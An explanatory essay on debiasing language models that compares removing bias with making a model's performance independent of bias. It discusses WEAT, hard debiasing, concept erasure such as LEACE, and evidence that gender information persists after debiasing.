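# Debiasing language models by making performance independent of bias

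## Two goals for debiasing a language model

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. People use it to write, translate, sort documents or help with decisions. Because people wrote the text, the model learns their habits of linking social groups with particular jobs, traits and roles. Most research on debiasing tries to remove those links from the training text or the finished model. A smaller body of work has a weaker aim. It accepts that some bias will remain and tries to keep it from affecting how well, or how fairly, the model does its task.

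### How a model comes to link "nurse" with "she"

The mechanism is easiest to see in a word embedding, a list of numbers (often about 300) that represents a single word. A program adjusts these numbers as it processes text, until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. Each list can be treated as a position in space, so we can compare the distances between words. If writers tend to use "nurse" in the same contexts as "she" and "her", then "nurse" ends up nearer to "she" than to "he", even though nobody wrote a rule linking women and nursing. "Doctor" ends up nearer to "he".

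Counting adjacent words would give a different answer. As Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues pointed out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers often leave common assumptions unsaid. "Nurse" still lies closer to the female words in an embedding, which draws on all the contexts in which a word appears. When they used an embedding trained on Google News text to complete "he is to doctor as she is to", the result was "nurse".

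Newer models, which work on whole sentences, show the same pattern. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has to complete a sentence about a young woman who often appears in a hospital by naming her job. Before debiasing, the model leans towards "nurse" rather than "doctor".

A link of this kind can affect a finished product. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, reported that Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with this pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". They tried 50 occupations, and the gender association of each word's embedding almost perfectly predicted which pronoun appeared in the translation. The same associations had a correlation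 of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The embeddings partly reflected who actually holds which jobs, which is a large part of why people disagree about removing these associations.

### What the word "bias" covers

Researchers use "bias" to mean at least three things. The first is a statistical regularity, in which a model links some trait, role or value more strongly to words for one group than to words for another. Caliskan and colleagues use the word in this wide sense, which includes morally neutral attitudes to flowers and insects. The second is a harmful stereotype, for which they reserve the word "prejudice". The third is unequal treatment of actual people, as when a screening program ranks a woman's job application below an equally good one from a man.

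A regularity may or may not lead to unequal treatment, and unequal treatment can occur without a stereotype. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) gives the example of dyslexic writers. Their spelling varies more than other people's, so a model may serve them worse even if the training data represent them proportionally.

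Whether a regularity does harm also depends on the task. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of the link between gender and occupation. It would be bad in a system that judges job applicants, but a system would need it to infer from historical job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

The literature often fails to distinguish these senses of bias. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers and found that they used "racial bias" for different findings. In some, an embedding placed African-American names near unpleasant words. In others, a program that rates the emotional tone of text scored sentences differently according to the names in them, or a detector of offensive language gave worse ratings to tweets with features of African-American English. The tweet ratings concern the people who write, while the name findings concern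 the people written about, so a remedy for one group may not help the other. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, found that 155 of 189 papers never defined bias explicitly and treated it as something negative to remove. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) proposes a more neutral reading, on which a bias is any departure from a standard of symmetry, whether or not it is harmful. A similarly neutral definition is useful for comparing the two goals, so bias here means a learned regularity about a social group, without assuming that it causes harm.

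### The removal goal and the independence goal

The removal goal is to eliminate bias from a model's data or internal representations. For embeddings, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined this precisely as placing a gender-neutral word such as "nurse" at equal distances from "he" and "she", while keeping "father" linked to "man". For models that predict words in a sentence, Lan and colleagues want the predictions to match whenever two prompts differ only in the group they mention. One of their tests uses CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. A model with no preference would favour the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time, and their method moved BERT, an older Google model, from 58.01% to 50.00% on gender.

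The independence goal is that any remaining bias should not affect the model's performance on its tasks. Performance means how well the model does a task against a stated standard, overall and for each group concerned. One part of this goal is equal performance for different groups of users, which Cabello and colleagues call empirical fairness.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort staff reports into maintenance, pharmacy and payroll, and the model still represents "nurse" as closer to "she" than to "he". The model correctly sorts 950 of 1,000 reports by women and 950 of 1,000 by men, and swapping "he" and "she" throughout the reports doesn't change where any of them go. This model fails the removal goal because the association between "nurse" and "she" remains, but it meets the independence goal on this task because that association doesn't affect how it sorts reports.

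The same link can have a different effect in translation. Before Deery and Bailey (2022) tested Google Translate for *The Bias Dilemma*, Google had changed it to offer both "he" and "she" for an isolated sentence such as the one about the doctor. They gave it a Turkish passage that means "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse." It translated the second sentence as "She is a nurse." The first sentence makes clear that the nurse is a man, but the system still produced the stereotyped pronoun. The output is both biased and a mistranslation, so the system failed the independence goal on this passage.

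A model's performance can therefore be independent of bias on one task but not on another. Being free of bias, however, would be a property of the model alone, which is much of the appeal of removing bias. Developers often release models that others use in applications the developers never hear about. Deery and Bailey note that if the released model were free of bias, every application built on it would be too, unless someone introduced bias later. Anyone who gives up on removing bias has to check each application separately.

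### The argument for the weaker goal

The case for preferring independence runs in three steps:

1. Bias cannot be fully removed from a language model or from the text it learns from.
2. People with biased implicit attitudes can still act fairly.
3. Debiasing should therefore aim at performance, so that the bias which remains does not affect how well the model does its tasks or whom it serves well.

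No single paper appears to make the whole argument. Its parts come from different authors, and each step needs testing against its own evidence.

Caliskan and colleagues make the strongest claim about the inevitability of bias, which is that a system cannot use language meaningfully without taking in human bias, because the same regularities carry both bias and meaning. Even if they are right, it does not directly follow that the goal of debiasing should change. Hospitals cannot eliminate infection, but they are right to keep reducing it. To justify changing the goal, a defender of the argument also has to argue that removing only some of the bias has too many drawbacks, or that it does little for the people it is meant to help.

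The step about people relies on psychology. An implicit attitude is an automatic association or evaluation that may conflict with what a person sincerely professes. Psychologists often measure it with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers associations from how quickly someone sorts paired categories. Caliskan and colleagues cite a 2016 report by Lee in which people's IAT scores did not predict how cooperatively they behaved in a laboratory. This result is thin support for a general claim about how people behave, and in the same passage they note that biases latent in language can reproduce a known case of discrimination in invitations to job interviews. People can also recall a rule such as "prejudice is bad" and act on it against their first association, but this does not establish that a language model can do the same.

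The conclusion also requires that the weaker goal be achievable and that it cover the harms people care about, and neither premise establishes these conditions. A model could sort every hospital report correctly and still make every nurse a woman when someone asks it for a story.

### Where the idea came from

The disagreement dates from the summer of 2016. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that a single direction largely captures gender in an embedding, and they used this to remove gender from words that should be neutral. They worried that embeddings could amplify existing bias. They imagined a search for a computer science doctoral student at a university whose student pages are identical except for the names. An embedding that places computing terms closer to male names would help rank John's page above Mary's, making women in the field even harder to find. They considered the objection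 that gender associations can be useful statistics, but still recommended erring "on the side of neutrality".

Bryson, a computer scientist who was working on the same phenomenon with Caliskan and Narayanan, replied in a blog post of 28 July 2016 titled "Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?" Bryson granted that machines which use language better than people do might improve how people talk, but worried about who would choose the improvements. Language has mostly changed through fashion and necessity, sometimes with a push from editors, academics or bodies like the Académie française, but now technology companies would set the norms. Bryson preferred to use AI to measure bias, so that people could change their culture deliberately.

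In a draft posted that August, Caliskan and colleagues turned this unease into an argument against debiasing embeddings. They described an AI system as perception followed by action. Debiasing an embedding, they wrote, alters what the system perceives and leaves it with an incomplete picture of the world. They called this "fairness through blindness" and gave several reasons for doubting it. Prejudice can return through proxies, which are other features that correlate with group membership. Ideas of what counts as prejudice differ between cultures and keep changing, so no one can write a lasting specification of what to delete. They also held that removal would necessarily reduce accuracy, although Bolukbasi and colleagues had found almost no loss on standard tests of embeddings.

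Their alternative was inspired by people whose behaviour differs from their implicit biases. A system would keep its associations but compensate for prejudice when it acts, using some counterpart to human explicit memory that designers could train or program "to avoid the expression of prejudice". This is the closest idea in the early literature to the independence goal. They admitted that it was a research programme rather than a method, and one of their practical suggestions still relied on removal, by choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible. When the work appeared in *Science* in 2017, Narayanan said in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that designers should stop trying to "sanitize or eliminate" biases, treat them as part of the language, and state explicitly what is acceptable.

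In 2022, Deery and Bailey took the comparison with people further. Orchestras that wanted to stop favouring men had musicians play behind a screen rather than waiting for their hiring panels to lose their biases. Deery and Bailey similarly propose controlling a language model's output while leaving the model itself accurate about how people use words. The comparison is a little awkward because a screen withholds information from the judges, which is close to the blindness that Caliskan and colleagues criticised. A screen also works only if nothing that passes through it reveals a person's group, and text contains many proxies for group membership.

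A year later, Cabello and colleagues compared 13 language models and found no correlation between how strongly a model linked gender with occupations and how unequally it performed for men and women. They concluded that researchers who want fairness should target it directly, but they still considered reducing associations useful for preventing poor inferences and stereotyped text. Their finding does not show that any one model meets the independence goal, because it relates two measurements across many models, while the goal applies to a particular model at a particular task.

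*Debiasing surgeon* (2024), from general machine learning research, comes closest to stating the weaker goal outright. It describes debiasing as the fair use of features, which "does not imply necessarily removal" of the biased ones, and adds that removing biased information makes the model worse when the task really depends on it.

Some researchers, including Lan and colleagues, still work on removing bias from models, but more researchers now look at what a model produces. Xu, He and colleagues (2025) object that most evaluations compare the probabilities a model assigns to biased and unbiased text, when users see only its responses. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) draws on psychological research that treats human prejudice as a habit that can be broken. It trains a model to spot the assumption in a biased input, apply a corrective step and then answer.

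## Why bias cannot be fully removed from data and algorithms

The case for the weaker goal of making performance independent of bias starts from the claim that nobody can fully remove bias from a language model or its training text. Some writers mean that removal is impossible in principle, because nothing in the text marks a harmful regularity as harmful. Others mean that it is impractical, because there is too much text and there are too many signs of group membership to find them all. Still others think removal is undesirable, because useful information would be lost too. Better filters would weaken the claim of impracticality but would not affect the claim of impossibility, so each claim needs its own test.

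### Bias as whatever a learning program finds

The argument that bias cannot be fully removed goes back to a draft that Caliskan and colleagues posted in August 2016 under the title *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The version in *Science* dropped "necessarily". They point out that in machine learning, bias means prior information, and no system can be intelligent without it. A learning program looks for regularities in data, and bias "is the regularities discovered", even if the program itself favours nobody.

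Prejudice is harmful bias, and they hold that people can identify it only by its consequences. An embedding may place flowers near pleasant words, and European American names nearer to pleasant words than African American names. Both facts are just distances between lists of numbers. Someone who knows the history of hiring in the United States can tell which one does harm, but the distances do not contain that history, so an algorithm that has only the distances cannot identify the prejudice on its own.

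Even people might hesitate to say whether some associations are prejudices that should be corrected. Psychologists using the IAT found that mental illness carries more stigma than physical illness. Caliskan and colleagues found the same pattern in embeddings, and ask whether it is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it.

### Measuring associations with WEAT

To show that ordinary text carries these regularities, they devised the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It follows the design of the IAT, with closeness between words in place of reaction time. The test needs two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words (A) and unpleasant words (B). Each target word w gets a score:

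s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Here "cos" is the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score means that w lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two sets of target words, X and Y:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

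The largest possible value is 2. A toy example with two flowers, two insects and invented cosines shows the calculation:

| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| daisy | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| wasp | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| flea | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 |

The flowers average 0.20 and the insects −0.20, a gap of 0.40. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.25, gives an effect size of 1.6. To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, the test splits the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the gap is larger. Four words can be split in too few ways to rule out chance. The real test used 25 flowers and 25 insects, and the probability of a larger gap arising by chance was below one in ten million.

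Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe, a published embedding trained on about 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies they wanted to match, leaving out some names that were too rare in the text. These are the effect sizes they reported beside the human ones:

| Association | People (IAT) | Embedding (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
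| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

They warn against comparing the two columns number by number. The IAT's effect sizes reflect how people's reaction times vary, while WEAT's "subjects" are words in an embedding that has already blended the writing of everyone who contributed to the text. The row on careers therefore doesn't show that the embedding is more than twice as biased as the public. The table does support a claim about direction, since the bias runs the same way in the text and in people in every row.

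Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, these names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Caliskan and colleagues assumed that closeness to pleasant words could represent an invitation to interview. The result therefore shows that the text contains a pattern matching the discrimination, but does not establish whether language helps cause it.

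All these figures come from one embedding, and a second one trained on Google News gave similar results. This is good evidence that large collections of English text carry human biases, but it cannot show that all such collections must, which is what "necessarily" implied. That claim depends entirely on the argument that prejudice shows only in its consequences.

### Definitions, facts and stereotypes about nurses

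WEAT measures word embeddings, which are simpler than today's language models. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, the linguist Resnik (2025) extends the argument to these newer systems and traces the problem to what developers train them to do. Resnik explains that training rewards a model for giving high probability to the words people wrote. What people write depends on what is in their heads, which includes stereotypes as well as grammar and everyday physics. A model that predicts text so well has probably captured a good deal of this.

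Statistically, nurses in the United States work in healthcare, tend to wear blue on the job, and tend to wear dresses to formal events. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means. The tendency to wear blue could easily change, but using it to guess who is a nurse harms nobody. However, a party guest who assumed that the woman in a dress, not the man in a suit, was probably the nurse would be stereotyping her, even if the odds favoured the guess.

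Resnik argues that a language model has no basis for distinguishing between definitions, harmless facts and stereotypes. "Nurse" appears far more often with "hospital" than with "theater", and far more often with "she" or "her" than with "he" or "his". The link with "hospital" comes from the word's meaning, while the link with "she" reflects how society currently divides jobs between men and women. Both links appear in the training text only as frequencies, so the model does not represent them as different kinds of information.

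Later training doesn't solve this, in Resnik's view. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. The raters have their own biases, and there are far fewer of them than there were people who wrote the training text. Norms also change over time. Wearing glasses, for example, carried a stigma during the Great Depression. The standard procedure penalises large departures from the original model, because without this penalty the model can start producing gibberish that scores well. Developers are therefore trying to reduce stereotypes while preserving the structure that contains them.

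Resnik also proposes measuring harmful bias by comparing two sets of output probabilities. One uses everything the model represents about an input, and the other leaves out whatever the model ought not to use, such as a person's race. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The published formula takes the reciprocal of this divergence, which would give the worst possible score to a model that used no forbidden information. The divergence itself fits the idea better, since it gives a score of zero to a model that contains a stereotype but never changes its output because of it. Such a model would meet the independence goal but fail the removal goal. Someone would still have to specify which information is forbidden.

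Resnik admits that this is an argument and not a proof. One gap is that a model could still store definitions and stereotypes separately, even though predicting text does not require it to. Text also contains some evidence of the difference, since people write about male nurses fairly often but rarely about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare, and they argue in print about which assumptions are unfair. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction when asked, but replies that such answers do not show how the model represents things internally.

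Evidence from inside models mostly favours Resnik. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) examines circuits in two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. A circuit here is the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces at least 80% of a model's behaviour on a task. The circuits for sentences in which gender follows from a word's meaning, such as one about a sister, overlapped heavily with those for sentences in which it follows from a stereotype, such as one about a nurse. In Llama, the circuit for naming the gender of stereotyped subjects also fully reproduced the model's behaviour when a pronoun had already indicated the gender. Switching off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers cut the average probability of such answers from 68% to 47%, but also cut the probability of correct factual answers from 91% to 80%.

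Some overlap was likely because both kinds of sentence end in the same choice between male and female words. Before the intervention, Llama gave the expected answer a probability of 91% when meaning settled the gender and 68% when only a stereotype suggested it, so it already treated words like "sister" and "nurse" somewhat differently. The findings suggest that facts and stereotypes are badly entangled in these models, but not that the models fail to distinguish them at all.

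### The lack of a neutral standard

Even a developer who could separate stereotypes from everything else would need to know what an unbiased model looks like. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, doubt that an unbiased state exists independently of context and people's norms. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm, so what counts as bias depends on which norm someone applies.

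About 85% of nurses in the United States were women in 2017. A model that linked "nurse" to female pronouns 95% of the time would be inaccurate. A model at 85% would be accurate, but the figure depends on social conditions, so it may mislead in another country or decade. Some generalisations are unfair to act on even when they are accurate and stable. Women are shorter than men on average, but it is discrimination to leave a woman out of a basketball team for that reason, since she may be taller than most men or simply a very good player. A developer cannot use statistics to decide whether to lower the nurse figure from 95% to 85% or to 50%.

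Formal definitions of fairness conflict in the same way. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, lists several, including "equal social group associations", which requires a neutral word to be equally likely whichever group the text is about, and "replicated distributions", which requires the word's probability to match a reference dataset. If 17 of every 1,000 sentences about women in the dataset mention nursing, against 3 of every 1,000 about men, a model that replicates the data has to keep those rates, while a model with equal associations needs the same rate for both groups, perhaps 10 per 1,000. A model can meet both definitions only if the rates in the dataset are already equal.

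Poibeau argues in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models* that debiasing itself expresses a point of view. People in different countries and political camps disagree about whether a link between gender and a profession is a bias, so there is no norm for a neutral model to meet.

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, limit this claim by pointing out that "biased" always means biased relative to some standard. A law or a benchmark can supply that standard when a system makes decisions about people, but when someone asks a model for a story, there is no decision to audit and nothing supplies a standard. The researchers prefer to describe a model's "positionality", meaning the standpoint that its training text, later tuning, instructions and conversations give to its output. Attempts to clean up text also express a standpoint. For example,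 a filter intended to remove harmful content from C4, a collection of web text, removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

All this is a good reason to distrust the phrase "bias-free model". It is a weaker reason to leave particular biases alone, because a developer can state a standard for a particular use and measure a model against it. Poibeau still recommends reducing bias, with different measures for different applications. The missing standard is also a problem for the goal of making performance independent of bias, which defines performance against a stated standard. When a model sorts hospital reports, the department each report belongs to provides that standard. A request for a story about a nurse has no such standard, so defining performance unaffected by bias is as hard there as defining an unbiased model.

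### Too much text and too many cues

One argument that removing all bias is impracticable is practical and does not depend on a theory of how models represent meaning. Ferrara (2023), in *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, notes that developers filter their training text, but some biased material still gets through because there is so much text and the filters are limited. Human reviewers and moderators can reduce the problem only "to some extent". Ferrara was judging the filters of 2023 and did not estimate how much they missed.

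*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection that better filters would not answer. A lender can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, but text has no such column. The paper gives the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and therefore had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "in Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with "in a country" hides the hint that Alice visited Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Other cues are harder to spot, such as first-person pronouns, which are more common in groups of lower social status. Existing models can easily guess a writer's age, location and gender from a Reddit profile.

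This is a strong argument that developers cannot hide group membership from a model trained on ordinary text, but hiding it is only one way to remove bias. A model could keep the information that Alice is Portuguese without linking Portuguese people to any bad trait, and developers can weaken a link by swapping "he" and "she" in the training text without deleting either word. It is harder to address every bias. Rudolph and colleagues point out that the established methods work only after someone has identified the groups or associations to change, so a bias that nobody has thought of is likely to stay. Anthis and colleagues also say they did not derive their claims mathematically, and they leave open how far a model could partly meet a fairness standard.

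### Losing useful information with the bias

Even if bias can be removed, someone might oppose removing it because useful information would be lost too. Caliskan and colleagues argued that "eliminating bias is eliminating information", whereas "eliminating prejudice takes more thought". To support this, they used a method closely related to WEAT to recover facts from a word embedding. They scored 50 names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jamie, by how closely the embedding linked each name to female words. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 United States census. This information could be very useful to a program, but it could also contribute to prejudiced expectations about which names belong in which jobs.

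General-purpose models make the conflict worse because one model serves people with opposite needs. Anthis and colleagues note that a lender may want to exclude gender from a decision, while someone drafting an email about a situation where gender matters needs the model to consider it. Doctors may need to consider sex or pregnancy. If developers removed everything that is sensitive in any setting, the model would have little information left for any task. This practical problem is separate from the question of whether it is right to make a model less accurate about the world.

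The strength of this objection depends on the association. Lowering the nurse figure from 95% to 85% makes a model more accurate, so nothing useful is lost. A translation program would probably also lose nothing useful if African American names were no longer further from pleasant words, although a historian studying prejudice might want to keep that pattern. The objection is strongest when an association is accurate and a legitimate task needs it.

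### From "not fully" to a weaker goal

Even if the argument for impossibility succeeds, it applies only to statistical methods used alone. Caliskan and colleagues wrote that nobody can eliminate prejudice "purely algorithmically", which leaves room for algorithms that draw on human judgement. For instance, in *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) used words that people had already sorted into those with stereotyped and those with factual gender associations. They reduced stereotyped predictions while keeping part of the factual gender signal.

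Resnik's conclusion is also limited to current general-purpose models, which learn from huge and largely unselected collections of text. Although Resnik is one of the strongest defenders of the inevitability premise, he wants to rebuild the models rather than accept their bias. He suggests building models that distinguish a word's stable meaning from what it conveys in a particular context, since nothing in the stable meaning of "nurse" concerns gender. He answers the objection that people are biased too by saying that a model's bias is part of its design, which people can change.

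Developers can remove much of the bias even if they cannot remove all of it. A developer who lowers the nurse figure from 95% to 86%, when the accurate figure is 85%, has removed nine-tenths of the excess. Caliskan and colleagues, Poibeau and Ferrara all favour reducing bias, though they believe nobody can eliminate it.

The case for making performance independent of bias rests on the practical claim that the models people use will keep some bias after developers have made a reasonable effort to remove it, even if full removal is possible in principle. The evidence supports this claim well, and that is enough to justify controlling the effects of the remaining bias. Justifying giving up on removal would also require showing that the drawbacks of removing more bias outweigh the benefits. That may be true for the link between "nurse" and "she" in one task but not for the link between African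 American names and unpleasant words in another.

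## What methods for removing bias have achieved

Researchers have been trying to remove bias from language models since 2016, and their results help test the claim that some bias will always remain. A failed attempt may show that removal is impossible, that it is possible but damages the model, or only that the method was incomplete. Most failures so far come from the limits of particular methods, and some recent methods do much better than earlier ones.

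### Subtracting gender from a word embedding

Bolukbasi and colleagues called the stronger of their two methods hard debiasing. It has three steps:

1. **Find the gender direction.** Take ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtract one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences are not identical, but a standard statistical technique finds the single direction that best accounts for them.
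2. **Neutralise.** For each word that should be neutral, subtract the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction. Then rescale the vector to a length of 1.
3. **Equalise.** Adjust each gendered pair so that its two words differ only along the gender direction, by the same amount on either side of neutral.

A made-up two-dimensional embedding shows why the last step is necessary. The first number in each vector represents gender, with positive values for female, and the second represents everything else about the word. Closeness is the cosine between two vectors.

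| Stage | nurse | she | he | Closeness of "nurse" to "she" | Closeness of "nurse" to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.60) | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralising | (0, 1) | (0.80, 0.60) | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After equalising | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.70) | (−0.71, 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Neutralising changes the gender value of "nurse" from 0.60 to 0, which leaves (0, 0.80), and rescaling turns this into (0, 1). "Nurse" is now closer to "he" than to "she", because the two pronouns also differ in the second dimension. Equalising gives both pronouns the average of their second values, 0.70, and sets their gender values to 0.71 and −0.71 so that each vector has a length of 1. "Nurse" is then equally close to both.

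Someone still has to decide which words should be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to find 218 words with gendered meanings, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words. They treated the rest as neutral and acknowledged that the choice was subjective.

Crowd workers judged 150 analogies that the embedding generated from "she" and "he". They found stereotypes in 19% of the analogies before debiasing and 6% afterwards. After debiasing, the embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician". Its score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0%. But equalising a pair of words also removes useful differences between them. For example, English speakers say "to grandfather a regulation", but never "to grandmother" one.

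By its own definition of bias, hard debiasing works perfectly, with almost no loss on the standard tests.

### Recovering the bias from a word's neighbours

In the two-dimensional example, "nurse" has only one dimension left after neutralising. A real embedding has about 299 left, and words that people associate with women can still be close together in those dimensions. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this indirect bias. They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to "softball". However, Bolukbasi and colleagues had no reliable way to measure the effect on the whole embedding.

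Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained in word embeddings after debiasing. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly female in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most strongly male, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then grouped the debiased vectors of these words into two clusters without using gender labels. They also checked whether a word's nearest neighbours still reflected its original leaning, and trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others.

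| Test | Original embedding | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correlation between a word's original leaning and its neighbours' | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| Words whose original leaning the classifier predicts correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first and last rows. Gonen and Goldberg also tested an embedding trained to concentrate gender in a single number, which users could delete. The classifier still predicted 96.53% of the words correctly.

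They argued that this hidden structure matters more than the distance between "nurse" and "she". A program that learns from a company's past hiring decisions could favour words typical of men's résumés without using any explicitly gendered word. They did not build such a program, so their tests show that the information is available but not that an application would use it.

The findings are strong evidence that hard debiasing is incomplete, but they do not show that removing bias is impossible, because the method subtracts only one direction. The tests also used the words with the strongest leanings, such as "petite" and "burly", whose bias is probably the easiest to recover. Some of the remaining similarity between words is legitimate. "Nurse" and "caregiver" both concern looking after people, and an embedding that separated them would represent their meaning less accurately.

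### What concept erasure guarantees

Concept erasure aims to do more than hard debiasing. It changes a model's vectors so that a classifier of a given type can no longer use them to predict an attribute such as gender. The best-known guarantee covers linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a vector by a fixed weight and add up the results.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers cannot tell groups apart if and only if every group has the same average vector. If the averages for women and men are equal, a linear classifier trained to predict gender with a standard measure of error can do no better than give everyone the same answer. The paper's method, also called LEACE, makes the smallest change to the vectors that equalises these averages.

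Two groups can still differ when their averages are equal. Suppose one number in the vector is 0 for every woman, −1 for half of the men, and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from this number in training. A classifier that checks whether the number is far from 0 identifies everyone correctly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. Language models are not linear, so they could in principle use such information.

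The guarantee also does not ensure equal performance. *LEACE* reports a test in which a classifier identified people's professions from BERT's vectors for their short biographies. The researchers measured how much the share of correct answers differed between women and men in each profession, and combined these differences into a typical gap. Erasing linear information about gender cut this gap from about 20 percentage points to 8, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the altered vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 16 points. Refitting therefore undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though the vectors no longer contained linear information about gender.

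*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless developers know in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) later reported erasing gender almost completely from GloVe embeddings, reducing the classifiers it tested to nearly random guessing. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give sufficient conditions for perfect nonlinear erasure, but these depend on assumptions that real data may not meet. The limits of LEACE are therefore better evidence that removal is incomplete than that complete removal is impossible.

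One real impossibility result concerns attributes that are correlated with the task. Suppose 50% of the women and 10% of the men in a collection of biographies are nurses. Suppose also that one number in each biography's vector averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and does not differ between women and men in the same job. Its average is then 0.5 for women and 0.1 for men, so it carries some information about gender just because it indicates who is a nurse. An eraser that makes these two averages equal must either stop the number from distinguishing nurses from other people or make it differ between women and men who do the same job.

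In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that this conflict is general for linear methods when both the task and the attribute have two categories. Their experiments used images. In one, the task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They then equalised the averages separately within each diagnosis, which recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE and left the tube about as hard to detect as before.

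The proof shows that developers cannot hide gender both across the whole population and among people in the same job while keeping the linear information about the job. If they only need to hide gender among people in the same job, they can keep the information that the task requires, so the proof does not rule out all debiasing.

### When a model relies less on a bias but stores more of it

The biography test separated what a model stores from how fairly it performs. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found cases where debiasing made a model's performance less biased but made the bias easier to extract from its internal representations. They studied dataset shortcuts, patterns that often lead to the right answer for the wrong reason, rather than social stereotypes.

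One task used to test these methods is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In a common training set, the answer is often yes when the second sentence reuses words from the first, so a model can learn to count shared words. This shortcut fails for "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse", which contain the same words but mean different things.

Mendelson and Belinkov compared several methods for discouraging shortcuts, which use a weaker model that learns the shortcut and then train the main model with more weight on examples that the shortcut cannot solve. To find out what the main model still stored, Mendelson and Belinkov trained a linear classifier on its internal vectors to detect whether the second sentence used only words from the first.

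With ordinary training, BERT was 38.9% accurate on sentence pairs where shared words point to the wrong answer. One of the debiasing methods raised this to 75.3%, but it also raised the linear classifier's accuracy in detecting shared words from 88.8% to 93.6%. The model relied less on the shortcut, even though information about it had become easier to extract. Strengthening the same method made this information even easier to extract.

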